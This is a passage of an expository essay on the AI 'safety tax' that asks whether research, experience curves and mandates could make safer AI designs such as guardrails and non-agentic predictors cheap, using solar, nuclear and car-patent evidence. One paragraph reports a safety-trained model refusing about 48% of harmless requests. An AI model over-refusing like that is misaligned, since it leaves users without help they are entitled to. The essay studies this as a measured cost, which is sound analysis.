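# Whether investment and mandates can make costly AI safety designs cheap

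## What makes a safer AI design uncompetitive, and how its cost could fall

Most ways of making an AI system safer have drawbacks. A filter on a chatbot's answers uses computing time. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it worse at mathematics. A system that only answers questions can't do some tasks that a rival able to take actions can. AI researchers use the term *safety tax*, or alignment tax, for the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe AI system compared with an otherwise similar system built without the safety measure. This gives companies with competitors a reason to leave safety measures out.

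The cost disadvantage of a safer AI design may not be permanent. Solar panels were once a very expensive way to make electricity, and their cost fell for forty years while governments paid for research and helped the market grow. A safer AI design may cost more today because of the design itself or because so little has been spent on developing it. Which explanation is right depends partly on what the extra cost consists of.

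### The parts of the tax

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, distinguished performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). His performance tax covers both losing a capability and keeping it at a higher price per answer. It helps to treat these two separately, which makes four taxes in total.

A developer pays the research cost once. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI retrained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size. If OpenAI had spent the same amount on a model ten times as expensive, an added cost of 10% would have fallen to 1%.

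The extra cost per use recurs with every answer. If a safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unsafe rival, computing costs double, which Leike calls a 100% tax. If it needs four answers on one task in ten, he puts the tax at 40%, though by the counting that gives 100% in the simpler case it should be 30%, since one of the four runs would have happened anyway. Ozzie Gooen, in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* (2026), points out that a safeguard doesn't have to apply everywhere. One that multiplies cost by 100 but applies to only 0.1% of an AI system's actions adds about 10% to the total. This works only if someone can tell in advance which actions are dangerous. Gooen thinks some are fairly obvious, such as work on frontier models, and that companies can route others through a few trusted systems, much as they restrict access to the company bank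 account.

Leike's example of delay is the time spent on the steps that turned GPT-3 into a usable assistant. They took OpenAI about nine months the first time and about three once the team could reuse its data and code. But he distrusted the example because the same steps will stop working on models whose output humans can't evaluate, and developers will then face a new delay.

Lost capability can be the largest part of what makes a safer design uncompetitive. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers and trained it on short, direct refusals. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its average accuracy on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they instead had the model rephrase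 the same safety examples in its own words before training, accuracy was 48.7% and the safety score was 96.3%. Changing the training data cut the accuracy loss from 39 points to 9, so in this case, at least, most of the loss came from the training method rather than from safety as such.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give this part of the tax a formula. Write J(θ₀) for a model's average reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) for the score afterwards. Then

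tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)),

so a model that reasons as well as before has paid nothing. By this measure their own training method is nearly free: on a model with 7 billion parameters, average performance on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests went from 65.5 to 64.8. But the same model then refused about 48% of harmless requests that merely look harmful, up from under 5%. Extra training on harmless requests brought the figure down to 22%. A user who gets a refusal to a legitimate question has lost capability too, and the formula misses it. Whether a safety tax has disappeared depends a good deal on which tests one runs.

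How large a tax makes a design uncompetitive depends on who uses the system. Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive for companies that sell access to language models, because their customers can easily switch suppliers. For AI systems that do safety research inside a laboratory, with no customers to lose, he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable. The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to plain models of similar size, because plain models are hard to get any help from.

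### Taxes that end and taxes that don't

The cost of safety also changes as AI becomes more capable, so a single percentage can't describe it fully. In his 2024 essay *safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt asks what level of safety S would avert the danger at each capability level C of a dangerous technology. If both are measured by the money or researcher time spent on them, the tax is the ratio of S to C, which can be plotted as a curve.

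Some safety problems need solving only once. Builders who have learned to use fire-resistant materials can use them in much taller buildings too, so S levels off while C keeps growing, and the tax shrinks. In computer security, defenders have to keep spending because each advance in the underlying infrastructure gives attackers new ways in. Most real cases seem to combine the two. Error-correcting codes, for example, solved the problem of noisy signals but slightly reduce the efficiency of every message. Research funding can eliminate a one-time cost but can only reduce a continuing one.

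Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to typically peak partway through a technology's development. A weak technology needs little protection, and a fully mature one has only running costs because there is nothing left to discover. In between, people have to pay for both safety research and running costs. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether the world manages to pay, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax finally settles. Coordination would be fairly easy if the tax never exceeded 0.1%, but not if safety at some point required a thousand times as much spending as capability. He tentatively places the peak for AI in the period when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If he is right, a safe design needs to become cheap before that period ends.

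The curve can also simply keep rising. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of competing developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. In it,

s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)  and  p = B · Xₚ^β.

Here s is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, p is performance, and Xₛ and Xₚ are the amounts of computing power that go to safety and performance. A and B are constants, α and β set how strongly safety and performance respond to computing power, and θ sets how much harder safety gets as performance improves. A developer who multiplies both Xₛ and Xₚ by c multiplies s by c^(α−θβ). If α = β = 0.5 and the developer quadruples both amounts, the odds of avoiding disaster improve by about 41% when θ = 0.5 but halve when θ = 2, even though the share of computing power that goes to safety is unchanged. The model doesn't determine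 which case holds for AI, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety scales with computing power than on how performance does. They note that θ can be low or even negative where unsafe products do badly in the market, as with self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that performs well but isn't safe.

### Agents, predictors and Scientist AI

The argument about neglected designs is mostly about systems that do not act. An *agentic* AI system pursues goals through its own chains of action. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists among its properties persistence (running for long periods and accumulating experience), autonomy (deciding when to act) and goal-directedness (planning towards an objective). One example is a coding agent that finds a bug, edits the files, runs the tests and tries again. A *non-agentic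 design* predicts, explains or answers, and leaves the acting to someone else.

AI systems can be more or less agentic. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence in *The Scientist AI*, and they want to limit the first two while keeping the intelligence. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. They say a language model that only predicts text has no such preference, but developers can easily give it one through further training or through software that sets it to work on a task.

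*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a non-agentic design called Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio now develops at his organisation LawZero. Its core is a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" a probability of 0.05. The Predictor learns from data that separate established facts from records of who claimed what, and its training does not reward it for the effects of its answers.

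Scientist AI would be uncompetitive partly because customers want work done, and a Predictor alone does none. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a further reason. Today's leading models come from a standard recipe: training on huge amounts of text, then on worked examples, then on human ratings. Scientist AI departs from this recipe, and Dung and Mai expect systems built that way to be substantially less capable for the foreseeable future. The safety methods to which they assign a low tax mostly fit the current recipe. This is their judgement, not a measurement, and they describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

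An *add-on safeguard* is a safety measure attached to an existing kind of system, such as a filter on its outputs. A *safe architecture* is a different kind of system, meant to be safe because of how developers build and train it. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, which draws on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, similarly divides ways to reduce the tax into making existing algorithms easier to align and advancing algorithms that are already alignable. Add-ons have a head start because they work with existing systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, presents its method as convenient because developers need only insert some synthetic text into their existing training data, with no new algorithm or architecture. Some of the tax on a safe architecture therefore comes from its being new, and an equally unfamiliar design with no safety benefit would face it too.

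Scientist AI could be an add-on to AI agents or a replacement for them. Bengio and colleagues want to use it as a tool for scientists, as a way to build smarter systems safely, and as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The safety tax of the guardrail would be mainly the cost of checking each action, while that of a Scientist AI that replaced agents would include the research cost and the lost capability. Neither tax can yet be estimated with any confidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain assumptions training is unlikely to yield a dangerous Predictor, but whether its predictions would be competitive depends on separate premises. The paper also gives requirements for the step that sorts facts from claims, but no finished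 algorithm.

### Four reasons a cost falls

The extra cost of a safe AI design could fall for several reasons. One is *learning by doing*, in which people who make and use a technology find cheaper ways to do so. MIT News gives the example of solar manufacturers, who improved their processes and produced fewer defective cells. Another is *economies of scale*, in which a larger operation spreads fixed costs over more units without needing new knowledge. *Induced innovation* occurs when a change in prices, demand or rules redirects research, as when a company funds work on cleaner engines because a law is coming. Some of the fall may also come from *general progress* that would have happened anyway, such as faster chips.

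A chart of falling costs does not show which of these caused the drop. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) describes two common ways to model a technology's cost, one against cumulative production (the experience curve) and one against time. When production grows by a steady percentage each year, the two models fit about equally well, so the same data can be consistent with production making the technology cheaper or with its cost falling regardless.

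The difference matters a lot for policy. Say an AI agent completes a task for $1.00 and a guardrail adds $0.20, a tax of 20%. If chips become twice as cheap, the task costs $0.50 and the guardrail costs $0.10, so the tax is still 20%. The guardrail is no more competitive than before, and a law requiring it would not have made the chips cheaper. Suppose instead that engineers who run the guardrail every day work out how to do the same check with half the computation. The guardrail then costs $0.10 on a $1.00 task, a tax of 10%. A legal requirement could bring that improvement sooner, because more companies would be running guardrails and looking for savings. It would also spread the research cost over more users and give firms a reason to pay for more research.

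In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik tried to separate the causes of the fall in solar panel costs. They broke the cost of a panel into measurable variables, worked out how much each had contributed to the decline, and attributed the changes to research and development, learning by doing or scale. Public and private research contributed most, though economies of scale came close after 2001. Policies that enlarged the market played a key part, mainly through private research and scale and less through learning by doing. Popular accounts of solar power thus credit the fall in cost to the weakest of the three mechanisms, learning by doing. It is also unclear how much of the scale effect AI could repeat. Guardrails aren't made in factories that can be enlarged, and much of their cost per use is computation, which doesn't fall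 per check as the number of checks grows.

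## How experience curves work and when they fail

An *experience curve* describes how a technology's unit cost falls as more units are made. Each time cumulative output (the total number of units ever made) doubles, unit cost drops by the same percentage, called the *learning rate*, whatever is causing the drop. People who hope that wider use would make a safer AI design affordable can use the curve to estimate roughly how much use that would take and what it would cost in the meantime. Such estimates have been fairly good for solar panels but would have been badly wrong for nuclear power.

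### The formula and the cost of catching up

The idea goes back to Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936. Each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the hours of labour needed to build one more fell by 20% (Ouassou, Straus and colleagues, 2021, *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*). *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright looked only at better manufacturing of a fixed design, not at new designs. Later researchers extended the idea from labour to all costs, and from single factories to whole industries.

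The formula is

c(x) = a · x^(−b).

Here, a is the cost of the first unit, c(x) is the cost of a unit once x units exist, and b sets how steep the curve is. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). Wright's 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Planners now use the formula well beyond aircraft. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to the magnets and lasers of fusion plants, which nobody yet runs commercially.

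Take a technology that starts at twice its rival's cost, and suppose that the rival's cost stays fixed. (If the rival is getting cheaper too, catching up takes longer.) Count output in multiples of what the world had made at the start. The technology breaks even when x^(−b) has fallen to one half, which happens at

X = 2^(1/b).

With a learning rate of 20%, X is about 8.6. With a learning rate of 11%, close to the figures for scrubbers and catalytic NOx control at coal power stations, X is about 62, or roughly seven times as much output. Because b is in the exponent, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in predicting when a technology will catch up.

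Until it does, someone has to pay the difference. The sum of that extra cost is the *learning investment*. If R is the rival's unit cost, each unit costs 2R·x^(−b) − R too much, and adding this up from x = 1 to x = X gives

L = R · [(X − 2)/(1 − b) − (X − 1)]

for every unit of starting output. That is about 2.1R at a 20% learning rate and 11R at 11%. If the world has already made 1,000 units and the rival costs $1 million, buyers or their governments pay about $2.1 billion extra at the faster rate and $11 billion at the slower one.

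The spending needed to cut a technology's cost by a given fraction grows in proportion to how much has already been built, and it isn't always clear what to count. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) shows how much this matters for electrolysers, the machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The stack, an electrolyser's core component, costs about $600 per kilowatt in a newer type known as PEM. Assuming a learning rate of 20%, Atouife and Jenkins estimate that halving this cost would take about $3 billion of worldwide spending on stacks if only PEM's own 1 gigawatt of past installations counts. If PEM shares an experience curve with the older alkaline type, the starting point is 24 gigawatts and the estimate is about $60 billion.

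Sharing experience makes further progress more expensive because a shared curve treats the 24 gigawatts as experience PEM has already benefited from, so the next doubling takes another 24. Atouife and Jenkins also call these sums learning investment, but they mean all spending on stacks. If we count only the excess over a rival at $300, the $3 billion falls to about $0.6 billion.

A non-agentic AI design raises the same question. Its experience curve could start from the design's own tiny record of use, or from the whole history of the language models with which it shares chips, software and training methods. Catching up looks far cheaper if the curve starts from the design's own record, but the formula doesn't determine which starting point is right.

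### Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants

Solar panels are the standard success story. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). The learning rate since the 1970s has been about 20%. Kavlak and colleagues collected figures of $29.07 a watt for 1980, $4.08 for 2001 and $1.08 for 2012, all in 2015 dollars.

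Solar power's earliest customers were willing to buy it at a high price. *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (Nemet 2005) describes how it was first put to practical use on the Vanguard I satellite in 1958, and how the US space programme was still nearly the only user that could afford it in the early 1970s. Safe AI may have a similar niche if Jan Leike is right that laboratories would accept a tenfold tax on systems that do safety research in-house.

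The United States then put more than $1 billion into solar research between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, and nearly all of the twenty most important improvements date from that decade. Universities and government programmes produced 10 of the 16 breakthroughs in cell efficiency, and Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, points out that none of these laboratories could have learned from large-scale production. Public policy then created a mass market. MIT News, citing Nemet, lists Japan, Germany, Spain, California and China as the places that drove demand. Germany bore high costs early, and countries that bought later got cheap panels without having paid to bring the price down.

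Solar electricity is now roughly 10,000 times cheaper than in 1957. It was already about 1,000 times cheaper by 2005, before Chinese panels reached world markets. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) credits China with half of the tenfold fall since then. Experience curves measure proportional falls, and the whole decline amounts to four tenfold falls, so China's share on that scale is about an eighth. The paper puts the share at 0.05% because it in effect measures the decline in dollars, and almost all of the dollar decline came while panels were still extremely expensive.

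Kavlak and colleagues traced the decline in solar panel costs mainly to research and scale, and also measured what changed in the panels themselves. Higher efficiency contributed the most, accounting for nearly 25% of the decline between 1980 and 2012. A typical panel turned 8% of the sunlight that reached it into electricity in 1980 and 15.2% in 2012. Over the same period, the silicon wafers thinned from 500 to 180 micrometres, and the share of output free of faults rose from 75% to 95%.

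Factories also grew, from about 17,000 panels a year to more than 3 million. In the model Kavlak and colleagues use, costs such as labour, electricity and maintenance fall by 17% per panel each time a plant doubles in size. Growth on that scale would cut these costs per panel by about three-quarters, even without any learning.

Nemet's 2005 study, which covers 1975 to 2001, similarly finds that plant size, efficiency and the cost of silicon mattered most. He concludes that experience explains all three only weakly. The 20% figure for solar therefore reflects a mix of research, scale and practice in proportions specific to solar, and a government that bought panels but funded no research might not have achieved it.

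Ouassou and colleagues give a version of the formula that keeps research separate:

C(x, y) = C₀ · (x/x₀)^(−b) · (y/y₀)^(−d),

where y is cumulative research spending, d is the strength of its effect, and C₀, x₀ and y₀ are the starting values. If an analyst leaves y out, the curve credits production with everything that research achieved. Most analysts do leave it out, because they lack the data.

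Factories make lithium-ion battery packs in large numbers, as they do solar panels, so a better process lowers the price wherever the batteries are used. Atouife and Jenkins attribute part of the rapid fall in cost to China's dense network of suppliers. Cheaper batteries also help fuel-cell cars, which use batteries and electric drive trains. This is a *spillover*, progress on one technology that improves another.

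The cost of electricity from US nuclear plants, by contrast, has generally risen by a factor of two or three since the first ones opened, and for several decades experts' cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three, as Farmer and Lafond report. They note that the cost of making electricity cleaner and safer has affected the price of both nuclear and coal power. The price per kilowatt-hour doesn't measure the benefit of the added safety. If the required level of AI safety keeps rising as systems become more capable, costs could likewise climb even as developers gain experience. However, Atouife and Jenkins cite evidence from South Korea that a single country can learn to build reactors more cheaply.

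### Which technologies learn quickly

Solar panels and batteries are small, standardised and made in factories by the million. Manufacturers can try a slightly better process with each unit and carry any improvement over to the next unchanged. Builders of nuclear plants get few such chances, and local labour, permits and suppliers make each project somewhat different from the last. Atouife and Jenkins build this contrast into their assumptions about electrolysers, giving the stacks a learning rate of 15% to 25% and the surrounding plant, engineering and construction only 5% to 15%.

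Solar and wind power show the same contrast. Baumgärtner and Farmer collected costs from 65 countries for solar and 68 for onshore wind, and separated the cost of the main equipment from the cost of everything else a project needs, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have become about 12% cheaper every year since 1990. Wind turbines have become 4% cheaper a year, but the rest of a wind project hasn't become cheaper. This is probably because solar panels stayed roughly the same size and installing them became routine, while turbines got cheaper largely by getting bigger, which made them harder to install.

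Parts that don't get cheaper matter more and more as the others do. Ouassou and colleagues write the total cost as

C(x) = C₀ · [(1 − α) + α · (x/x₀)^(−b)],

where α is the share of the starting cost that can fall. Go back to the technology that starts at twice its rival's cost, with a 20% learning rate. If 30% of its starting cost can never fall, break-even moves from 8.6 times the starting output to about 49 times. If half of it can never fall, the technology never breaks even. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind to run into a floor of this kind, at about $35 per megawatt-hour.

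Complexity also slows learning. Engineers often improve a product by trial and error on one part at a time. In a complex design, a change to one part may help only if several others change with it, and such coordinated improvements are rarer. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) mention this in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* as one reason learning rates differ so much between products.

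It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. Copies of a guardrail are identical, so it is as standardised as a product can be. But copying it costs almost nothing, so copies can't be the units the curve counts. One could instead count checks performed or models trained, and each choice would give a different curve. A design still in the laboratory may not follow a curve at all. Ouassou and colleagues warn that the formula holds only once a technology is on the market, and that its cost may rise before then.

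### Does output lower cost, or does low cost raise output?

People buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, and this alone can produce a convincing experience curve. Advocates of subsidies read such a curve as showing that making more of a product lowers its cost. In *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, Nordhaus (2009) worked out how misleading the curve can be.

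In his model, cost falls for two reasons. Outside progress lowers it by h a year whatever happens to output, and learning lowers it by b times g, where g is the growth rate of output. Output in turn grows by z a year for reasons unrelated to price, plus ε times the fall in price, where ε measures how strongly buyers respond. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative output doesn't measure b. The slope of the plot is

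β = (h + b·z) / (ε·h + z).

Suppose experience does not lower cost at all, so b = 0. Outside progress lowers cost by 1% a year, demand grows by 4% a year on its own, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1%. Output then grows by 5% a year while cost falls by 1%, so the analyst finds a slope of 0.2, which implies a learning rate of 13% when the true rate is zero. If the true b is 0.25, a learning rate of 16%, the analyst finds a slope of 0.4, a learning rate of 24%. The estimate is exactly right only when there is no outside progress.

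Nordhaus got equally strange results from real data. He fitted curves to 34 major US industries, and only 4 had a b in the plausible range between 0 and 0.5. The median was 1.16, which would mean cost falls by more than half with every doubling. When he also let cost fall steadily with time, the new estimates of b were almost uncorrelated with the old ones.

Policy models that choose between energy technologies are especially vulnerable to inflated learning rates. They assume that each unit made today lowers the cost of every later unit, so a technology with an inflated rate looks cheaper than it is. With a b of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5%, Nordhaus finds that the error can cut the apparent cost of one more unit by 39% to 51%.

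Isopropyl alcohol, one of the 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), illustrates the problem. Its experience exponent, b, is 1.68, which taken literally means that doubling cumulative output would cut its cost by 69%. More likely, its cost was falling by about 4% a year for other reasons while cumulative output grew by only 2% a year.

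Nordhaus's broad category of outside progress, however, includes research and economies of scale, both of which a bigger market can encourage. His argument is a reason not to credit the whole decline to learning by doing, but a subsidy or a legal requirement might still have lowered the cost in other ways.

Measuring the effect of output on cost requires a case where output changed for reasons other than price and didn't grow at a steady rate, since steady growth would look the same as a time trend. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found such a case in US military production during the Second World War. Orders depended much more on military need than on price, and they rose sharply, levelled off and then collapsed. Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling.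 This suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

They put together three sets of data: monthly labour hours for 152 series of ships, aircraft and vehicles, unit costs early and late in the war for 523 products, and price indices for the contracts of different War Department branches. In each they estimated the effect of cumulative output alone, and then together with a steady time trend that stands for outside progress. Converted into learning rates, their main estimates are:

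| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Time trend's share of the cost decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Both influences appear in all three and contribute about equally overall. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion. Nordhaus was therefore right that simple curves exaggerate the effect of output, but the effect is real, and a large enough jump in demand should bring costs down faster.

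The evidence is strongest for labour hours. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears once each branch has its own time trend, though the margins of error are too wide to rule out an effect. The study also can't separate learning by doing from research that grew alongside production. Much of the war effort was mass production of fixed designs, as in Wright's original case, whereas AI developers frequently replace theirs.

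The even split also partly reflects how fast output grew during the war. In the contract data, cumulative output grew by about 3.5% a month. Had it grown half as fast, with the same coefficients, experience would have accounted for only about 30% of the decline. If demand builds slowly, outside progress would therefore account for a larger share of the decline than the wartime average suggests.

Suppose the technology that starts at twice its rival's cost has a measured learning rate of 20%, but half of the decline would have happened anyway. The b attributable to production is then 0.16 rather than 0.32, and reaching break-even through production alone takes about 74 times the starting output instead of 8.6. The other half of the decline still happens at no extra cost, but it helps the technology catch up only if it lowers the rival's cost by less. Faster chips, for example, would lower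 both costs equally.

Lafond and colleagues found large differences between products in the wartime data and conclude that stimulating demand is likely to work only for products whose costs have responded well to experience in the past. This advice is hard to apply to a new technology because it has no cost history.

### How well the curves predict

Whatever causes the decline, an experience curve could still be a good forecasting tool. Farmer and Lafond tested the simplest alternative, a time trend in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year, on 53 technologies. For each possible past date, they fitted the trend to the previous five years' changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. Long-term trends were fairly consistent, and the size of the errors was predictable.

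Lafond and colleagues (2017) ran the same kind of test on experience curves, which did only slightly better than the time trend. The result is weak because they gave the experience curves the true figures for future output, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. In an earlier comparison, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's formula also did best, with the time trend close behind. The comparison's measure of error, the square root of the logarithmic error, typically grew by 2.5% for each year ahead.

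The two methods nearly tied because output of most products in the data grew at a fairly steady rate. When cumulative output grows by r a year and cost falls by μ, the two formulas are equivalent, with b = μ/r. For solar panels, μ was 0.121 and r was 0.318, so b is 0.38, a learning rate of 23%. Lafond and colleagues got the same b by fitting the experience curve directly. Their table gives a b of 0.07 for wind turbines, a learning rate of about 5%. A forecaster who expects business as usual can therefore ignore output. Predicting the effect of a subsidy or mandate does require the experience curve, and the prediction holds only if higher output causes lower costs.

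The tests also give a formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be. If σ is the typical yearly scatter around the curve, m the number of past yearly changes and τ the number of years ahead, then under steady growth the expected squared error, in logarithms, is

σ² · (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term accounts for future shocks, which accumulate, and the τ²/m term accounts for the chance that the forecaster has misjudged the slope. For solar panels, σ is about 0.145. With forty years of data, a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.7 in either direction. With five years of data, the factor is 2.2, so a forecast of $1.00 implies a range of about $0.45 to $2.20. Shocks that carry over from one year to the next widen the range further.

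The choice of data can matter as much as the formula. Nemet compared two surveys of world solar prices, which gave learning rates of 26% and 17%. Assuming that output would grow by 15% a year, he calculated when panels would reach $0.30 a watt, roughly the price at which they could compete with conventional power. The first survey gave a date of 2039 and the second 2067. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 price at about $0.26 a watt. Both dates were far too late, probably mainly because output grew much faster than 15% a year. An experience curve predicts cost only for a given amount of output, and it is often harder to guess how much of a technology people will buy.

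The same uncertainty affects forecasts made today. If solar costs keep falling at their historical yearly rate, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, compared with $43 for wind. But solar and wind can't keep growing at their current pace, because they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. With slower growth, the experience curve gives a solar cost of $12 to $15.

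All these tests make the curves look somewhat more reliable than they are, because they leave out most of the failures. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and gas pipelines. That is reasonable for predicting how long an established trend will last, but a government deciding whether to back a new design doesn't yet know whether the design's costs will improve.

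## How prices, rules and past research steer innovation

Experience curves don't show how researchers choose what to work on. Research did more to make solar panels cheap than experience making them did, so a tax, subsidy or law that gets researchers to work on a safer AI design might lower its cost well before many people use it. Most of the evidence that policy can do this comes from energy and cars.

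### Do higher prices redirect research?

The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If wages rise, for example, labour-saving machines become more worth inventing. This was the original theory of induced innovation, which economists could test only indirectly for decades. Popp (1999), in a draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, points out that most tests looked at the results of innovation because nobody had good data on the research itself. Economists could measure research more directly once patent records were computerised.

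In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, published in 2002, Popp found that energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge both had strong positive effects on patenting. He studied US patents from 1970 to 1994 in eleven fields, including solar energy, fuel cells and heat pumps. He dated each patent by its application, which closely follows the research behind it, and measured each field's share of all applications so that a general rise in patenting wouldn't look like a response to energy prices. He used citations between patents to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to inventors.

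Energy prices had a moderate but fast effect on patenting. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) gives a long-run elasticity of 0.354, so a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises energy patenting by about 3.5%. Its estimates imply that half of this increase happens within about four years. Solar energy patents rose far more sharply, from 10 in 1972 to 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. The US government began its large solar research programme at about the same time, so the oil price probably wasn't the only cause.

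Patenting in most of these fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp's explanation is that discoveries within a field get harder to make. Later inventors were less likely to cite the newer energy patents than the older ones, which suggests that the newer ones gave them less to build on. If the same holds for AI, a dollar spent early on a neglected design will produce more progress than a dollar spent later.

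Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins studied products rather than patents in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999). They took the prices and energy use of air conditioners and gas water heaters from several decades of Sears catalogues. At any given time, a manufacturer can build a cheap model that uses a lot of energy or a more expensive one that uses less. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins estimated how this trade-off changed as technology improved and, separately, which of the possible models manufacturers chose to sell.

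Higher energy prices had little measurable effect on the overall pace of improvement, but they changed its direction for some products. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) reports that innovation made air conditioners cheaper while energy prices were stable and more efficient after the oil price rises. *Fueling the innovative process* adds that the effect was larger for cooling than for heating, and that manufacturers also began to sell more of the efficient models they already knew how to build. The original study also tested efficiency regulations, and Popp reports that energy prices had the largest effect. Rules still helped, since the range of models on sale responded more to energy prices once the government required energy labels.

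A mandate's early results can be misleading. A rule that makes firms use a known technique, as with the efficient models that manufacturers already knew how to build, can bring quick improvements without any invention, but those improvements run out.

### Clean and dirty car patents

The most detailed of these tests comes from the car industry. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. To screen out worthless inventions, they kept only those with patents in the United States, Europe and Japan.

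Fuel taxes changed at different times in different countries, and each firm depends on some countries' markets more than others. Aghion and colleagues calculated a fuel price for each firm by averaging prices across countries, weighted by where the firm had sought patents before 1986. They assumed that firms seek patents where they expect to sell. Because two firms could face different price changes in the same year, the researchers could separate the effect of fuel prices from anything that affected the whole industry at once.

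The table shows how much patenting changes with a 10% increase in each influence, by their main estimates.

| 10% increase in | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | +9.7% | −5.7% |
| The firm's own past clean research | +3.1% | no clear effect |
| The firm's own past dirty research | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Other firms' clean research in the same countries | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| Other firms' dirty research in the same countries | −1.7% | +1.5% |

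A higher fuel price shifts research toward using less fuel, as Hicks would have expected. But firms also tend to keep researching the technologies they have worked on before, and those that other firms near their inventors are working on. Experience with combustion engines helps a little with research on electric cars, but it helps four times as much with further research on combustion engines.

Direct policies had weaker effects than prices. Neither government research subsidies nor limits on exhaust pollutants had a significant effect on clean or dirty patents. Most of the subsidies went to energy efficiency, and patents for more efficient combustion engines rose by about 0.8% for each 10% increase in subsidies. The measure of exhaust rules was crude, a score from 0 to 5 for how strictly a country limited pollutants, so its null result is weak evidence about rules in general.

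The estimated effect of fuel prices on clean patents also depends somewhat on the statistical method. One standard alternative gives a much smaller estimate, with a margin of error so wide that the true effect could be zero. Aghion and colleagues distrust that method because it can't properly account for a firm's current patents influencing its later ones, which they think happens. When they use fuel taxes instead of full fuel prices, a 10% tax increase is associated with 4% more clean patents and 2.3% fewer dirty ones.

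They then used their estimates to simulate the future. With fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the stock of clean knowledge caught up with the dirty stock only well after 2030. With a permanent 10% price rise it was still behind in 2030, but with a 40% rise it caught up by 2020. In another run, they stopped new patents from adding to the knowledge that firms build on. The gap between clean and dirty knowledge was then smaller without a price rise, but the 40% rise did much less to close it. Past research therefore slows a new technology until policy is strong enough to redirect firms, and then speeds it up.

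### Why a lead in research feeds itself

Acemoglu and colleagues' model of directed technical change explains how this can happen even when researchers care only about profit. It has a clean technology, a dirty technology and a fixed number of scientists, who each choose one of the technologies to work on every year. A successful scientist improves one machine by a fixed percentage and earns that machine's profits for a year.

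The expected profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

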